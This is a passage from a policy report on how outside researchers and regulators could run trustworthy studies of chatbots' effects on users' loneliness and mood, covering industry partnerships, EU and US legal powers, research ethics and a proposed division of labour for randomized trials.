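| Regulator or auditor | No clear power | Only by commissioning a survey | Yes, through company records | Partly, because of confidentiality | Mostly |

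These ratings are judgments about what each could do under present laws and contracts. Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as OpenAI did about GPT-4o's flattery, but readers can't tell what a company has left out. If a company compared ten pairs of models and published only the three comparisons that came out well, all three could be accurate and still give readers the wrong overall impression.

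Statistical and health agencies can draw a random sample of the whole population, ask validated questions and sometimes link the answers to medical records, but they don't control which model each person gets.

### What companies give their partners and what they keep

The best-documented partnership is the 2020 election project, in which 17 outside academics worked with researchers at Meta. At the start, Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions. The academics controlled the study designs and the interpretation of the results.

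Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as its official rapporteur and followed more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained his reasons in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Meta paid for the studies, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let the academics invent new versions of the feed to test, which seems to conflict with the promise not to restrict their questions.

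Some of the influence was harder to pin down. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. This may have been a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first, the studies in which they expected the smallest effects. They may have recommended this because the experiments were the quickest to analyse, but many of the first headlines were about how little Facebook mattered.

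The academics' contracts couldn't fix the problem raised in the later dispute over Meta's emergency changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment, but the public still doesn't know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms, unlike academics, register nothing in advance, so a company that knew it was under study could improve its product for the study.

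The project was also slow. The feed experiments ended in December 2020, and the first papers appeared in July 2023. An AI company might replace its main model several times in two and a half years, so the results would describe a product that was no longer available.

Anthropic tried a smaller partnership in 2026, letting three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, using the Clio tool (now called Anthropic Insights). The groups received only totals and descriptions.

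The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy, so the partners could publish findings that embarrassed it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company's legal and privacy teams approved the questions, and its staff read every description before releasing it. They removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of conversations in each study, and gave the partners a brief reason each time. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and couldn't.

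Anthropic has published the exact results its partners received, so anyone can check the partners' interpretations. Checking how Claude labeled the conversations is much harder. The partners had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that lean toward casual and creative use. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with real Claude conversations, and Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. Anthropic's research team also chose the partners, from groups it already knew, and made the final decision about what to share.

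The design of these studies is the main limitation for studying changes in mood. Each study drew a new random sample of conversations, so nobody could follow a person from one month to the next. The partners had no survey answers and didn't assign users to different conditions. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but either could have caused the other. METR came a little closer to identifying a cause because its sample of coding conversations spanned a model release, though early users of a new model may differ from everyone else.

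Of the three partnerships, only the one between OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot and measured loneliness. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI analysed its own logs, and MIT ran the preregistered trial with approval from an ethics board. Their joint statement includes no terms for reviewing or publishing results, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI could have blocked them. OpenAI employees were also among the trial's authors. The partners did publish the unwelcome finding that heavy users ended up lonelier, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't tightly control what was published.

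Companies can also fund research without taking part in it. Anthropic has offered $5 million in grants for independent work on users' well-being. The grants pay for tests of how models behave, for example when a user in distress reveals thoughts of self-harm only late in a long conversation. Such tests could show that a model responds badly, but they don't measure how its users are doing.

### Measuring without a company's permission

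Velez and colleagues could test covert persuasion without an AI company's agreement because they built their own service on models that anyone can rent. They could also set the chatbot's instructions, keep the logs and publish what they liked. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work.

This approach would be hard to scale up. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled and 3,160 stayed active enough to be randomized, or about 1 in 1,570 of those emailed. At that rate, a trial with 17,400 people per group would need about 55 million invitations. A good baseline survey would cut this to about 27 million, but only 12.1 million voters in the three states had usable email addresses. Higher payments or advertising might attract more people, though perhaps not people who use chatbots in the usual way. Participants could import a summary of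 their preferences from their usual assistant, which made the service more familiar, but they were still being paid to use a research project's chatbot.

Researchers can use a browser extension to study the chatbot that people already use. Zhao and colleagues used one to block AI assistants, and the researchers who studied hostile posts on X used one to change what volunteers saw. An extension could probably also make ChatGPT colder for half of a group of consenting volunteers by adding a hidden instruction to each of their messages. This would let researchers randomize the chatbot's manner, though not the underlying model, without OpenAI's help. The extension would miss conversations on phones, could stop working whenever OpenAI redesigned its website, and might break the company's terms of use. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and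 colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers in meetings about data access.

People can also download their chat histories and donate them. These histories contain real conversations, including those on phones, and may go back years. But donors choose to take part, can first delete anything embarrassing, and may reveal a friend's secrets. Even among the paid participants in the deactivation trial, only about half shared their ChatGPT usage records at the follow-up, and those records didn't include any conversations. Donated histories can't show cause and effect by themselves, so they would be most useful when added to a trial or a panel survey, where they could replace people's guesses about how much they use a chatbot.

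### What public authorities can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers over a general chatbot. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on the risks of online services. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing harm to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 40 of the law will then let researchers request data from the company.

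It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat, often without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators or courts disagree, researchers may struggle to get data on the conversations most relevant to loneliness. The strictest duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they miss smaller companion apps, where people may be more attached to the chatbot.

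Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the company for information that is already public, which is of little use for studying private conversations. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) warns that platforms can still screen these applicants. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that only the company holds, if a national regulator first vets them and their plans, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. Coimisiún na Meán is the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply if they are independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU.

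The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists data that researchers may request, including the results of A/B tests, people's histories of what they saw and did, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. A company can't refuse simply because the data are commercially sensitive, although the regulator may then require tighter security. In principle, researchers could survey several thousand consenting users and ask OpenAI for those users' records.

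But the law only lets researchers see experiments that companies have already run, and they can't use it to require new ones. A company can object that the requested data don't exist. If OpenAI compared two models on thumbs-up ratings and never asked anyone about loneliness, it has no results on loneliness to hand over.

The process is also laborious. According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a national regulator turns the application into a formal request, the company can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Pierri and colleagues add that researchers often need a grant to pay for the months spent applying for data, but need data to win the grant. Still, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

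American authorities have narrower powers. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The power it used lets it compel written answers and existing documents, but not order a new experiment. A California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Like any count of flagged conversations, that number could change just because a company adjusted its detection software.

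The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, can run its own trials but has no legal power to make a company run one. Kirk and colleagues carried out their month-long trial there, using an open model so that they needed no company's approval. The institute is therefore more like a well-funded university lab than a regulator. It can assign participants to different versions of a model and publish the results, but it can't randomize which model ChatGPT's own users get.

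None of these authorities clearly has the power to order a randomized comparison. The European Commission may come closest, because the Digital Services Act lists testing algorithms among the steps companies can take to reduce a risk, but it is legally unclear whether the Commission could require an experiment that surveys users. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration can require a company to run a clinical trial of a drug already on sale. Legislators could give a chatbot regulator a similar power.

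Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for academics to keep up, so regulation should compel the companies to measure and disclose their own effects. This would remove the excuse that no data exist. But unless someone else collected the outcomes, it would also return the measuring to the companies, which have the most to lose from the results.

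### Is it ethical to experiment on users' moods?

A company that tests two models to improve its product usually needs no outside approval. American rules on human research mainly bind federally funded work, and users have already accepted the terms of service. A university running the same comparison for publication would normally need an ethics review and often each participant's consent. The rules therefore make it easier to run an experiment privately than openly. Facebook's study of emotional contagion caused an outcry partly because it was published, while companies kept running other tests that outsiders never heard about.

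Defenders of measurement argue that releasing a new model to everyone is also an experiment, but without a control group. Suppose the new model lowers well-being by 0.03 SD. In a trial with 17,400 people on that model, about 70 more would fall below the low threshold. If the company released it to 1.2 billion people without measuring anything, nearly 5 million more would, and no one would find out. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people object to a randomized comparison of two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone.

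This argument is strong for comparing two models that the company might reasonably release anyway, but much weaker for versions made to find out how much harm they do. Facebook hid friends' cheerful posts to see what would happen, not because it was considering a gloomier feed. Someone who accepts frequent product updates hasn't agreed to a chatbot that researchers deliberately made colder. The argument also doesn't cover what the research itself adds, such as questions about suicidal thoughts or a file linking a person's answers to her conversations.

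Getting consent addresses most of these objections, and researchers can do it without revealing the hypothesis. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information but not what it would be about, and ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. A company could tell volunteers that their chatbot may differ in tone or accuracy for six months, let them return to the standard version at any time, and explain everything afterward. The results would describe only volunteers, which seems an acceptable limitation when the questions concern mood.

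Deciding what to do about vulnerable users is harder. Both of the OpenAI and MIT studies excluded people who reported being under 18, but minors could still use ChatGPT outside the research. People with a history of depression would also keep using chatbots if a trial excluded them, and researchers could then declare a model safe without having tested it on the people most likely to be harmed. One compromise is to include adults at higher risk only when both models have passed the same safety tests and the company has no reason to expect one to be worse. Teenagers would need a separate study with their parents' permission, and nobody in an acute crisis should be enrolled.

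Researchers also have to decide how to respond when someone is in danger. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations so that the team could respond, which meant they could read what participants had written. Participants should be told this before they agree to take part, even though it might make them less candid.

A stopping rule says when to end the trial early, and it must account for chance. If researchers check the data five times and stop at the first difference with p < 0.05, they will stop about 14 percent of trials in which the models have identical effects. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common alternative, requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors at the first of five checks and about 2.04 at the last. In a trial designed to detect 0.03 SD, the difference would have to exceed about 0.11 SD to stop the trial at the first check. A rule this strict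 limits false alarms but would be a poor safeguard against rare, severe harms. An independent board should therefore also review every suicide attempt or psychiatric admission that participants report, and be able to stop the trial without waiting for statistical significance.

### A division of labor

The company would assign the models, because only it can. It would pass the contact details of consenting users to an outside survey body, such as a national statistics office or a university survey center, which would run the baseline survey and every later one.

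Neither side should be able to see the result early. The company would know which model each person had but not their answers, while the survey body would have the answers but know the groups only as A and B. A third party, perhaps a university statistician employed by neither, would join the two files in a secure computing environment and run code that the team had registered before the first follow-up survey. Only the safety board could see results earlier. Meta accepted a weaker version of this rule in 2020, under which executives outside the research team were not supposed to learn the results until a few weeks before publication.

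The registered plan should name the main outcomes, the smallest effect that would matter and every follow-up survey. The company should also record each change to either model in the same public register on the day it makes the change. Researchers without a commercial stake also need to register a plan and keep to it. Velez and colleagues registered a second survey for four weeks after the end of treatment, but decided not to run it because the first effect was so small. They disclosed this, and the decision made sense for their budget, but nobody knows whether the effect of covert persuasion lasted.

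The company's right of review could sensibly follow Anthropic's pilot, covering privacy, security, confidential information and factual errors within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The company could publish a reply alongside the results but couldn't delay them. To keep funding from giving any company influence, several companies could pay into a common fund managed by a research council. With a good baseline survey, a trial able to detect 0.03 SD needs about 17,700 people to complete it. Paying each of them $10 for each of three surveys, the amount Velez and colleagues paid for their final one, would cost a modest $530,000 or so, before staff and recruitment.

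Legal risk is more likely than cost to stop a company from taking part. Anyone suing the company could use a finding of harm as evidence, and the company can truthfully say it has no such evidence if it never looks. A confident company may volunteer because a good result would be more convincing from an outside body, but the companies with the most worrying products have the least reason to do so. Regulators could change this by treating such a study as good evidence that a company had assessed the risks to well-being, and by asking companies without one how they know their models are safe. If a company withdrew partway through, the survey body would publish the answers it had already collected, the date of the withdrawal and the company's stated reason.
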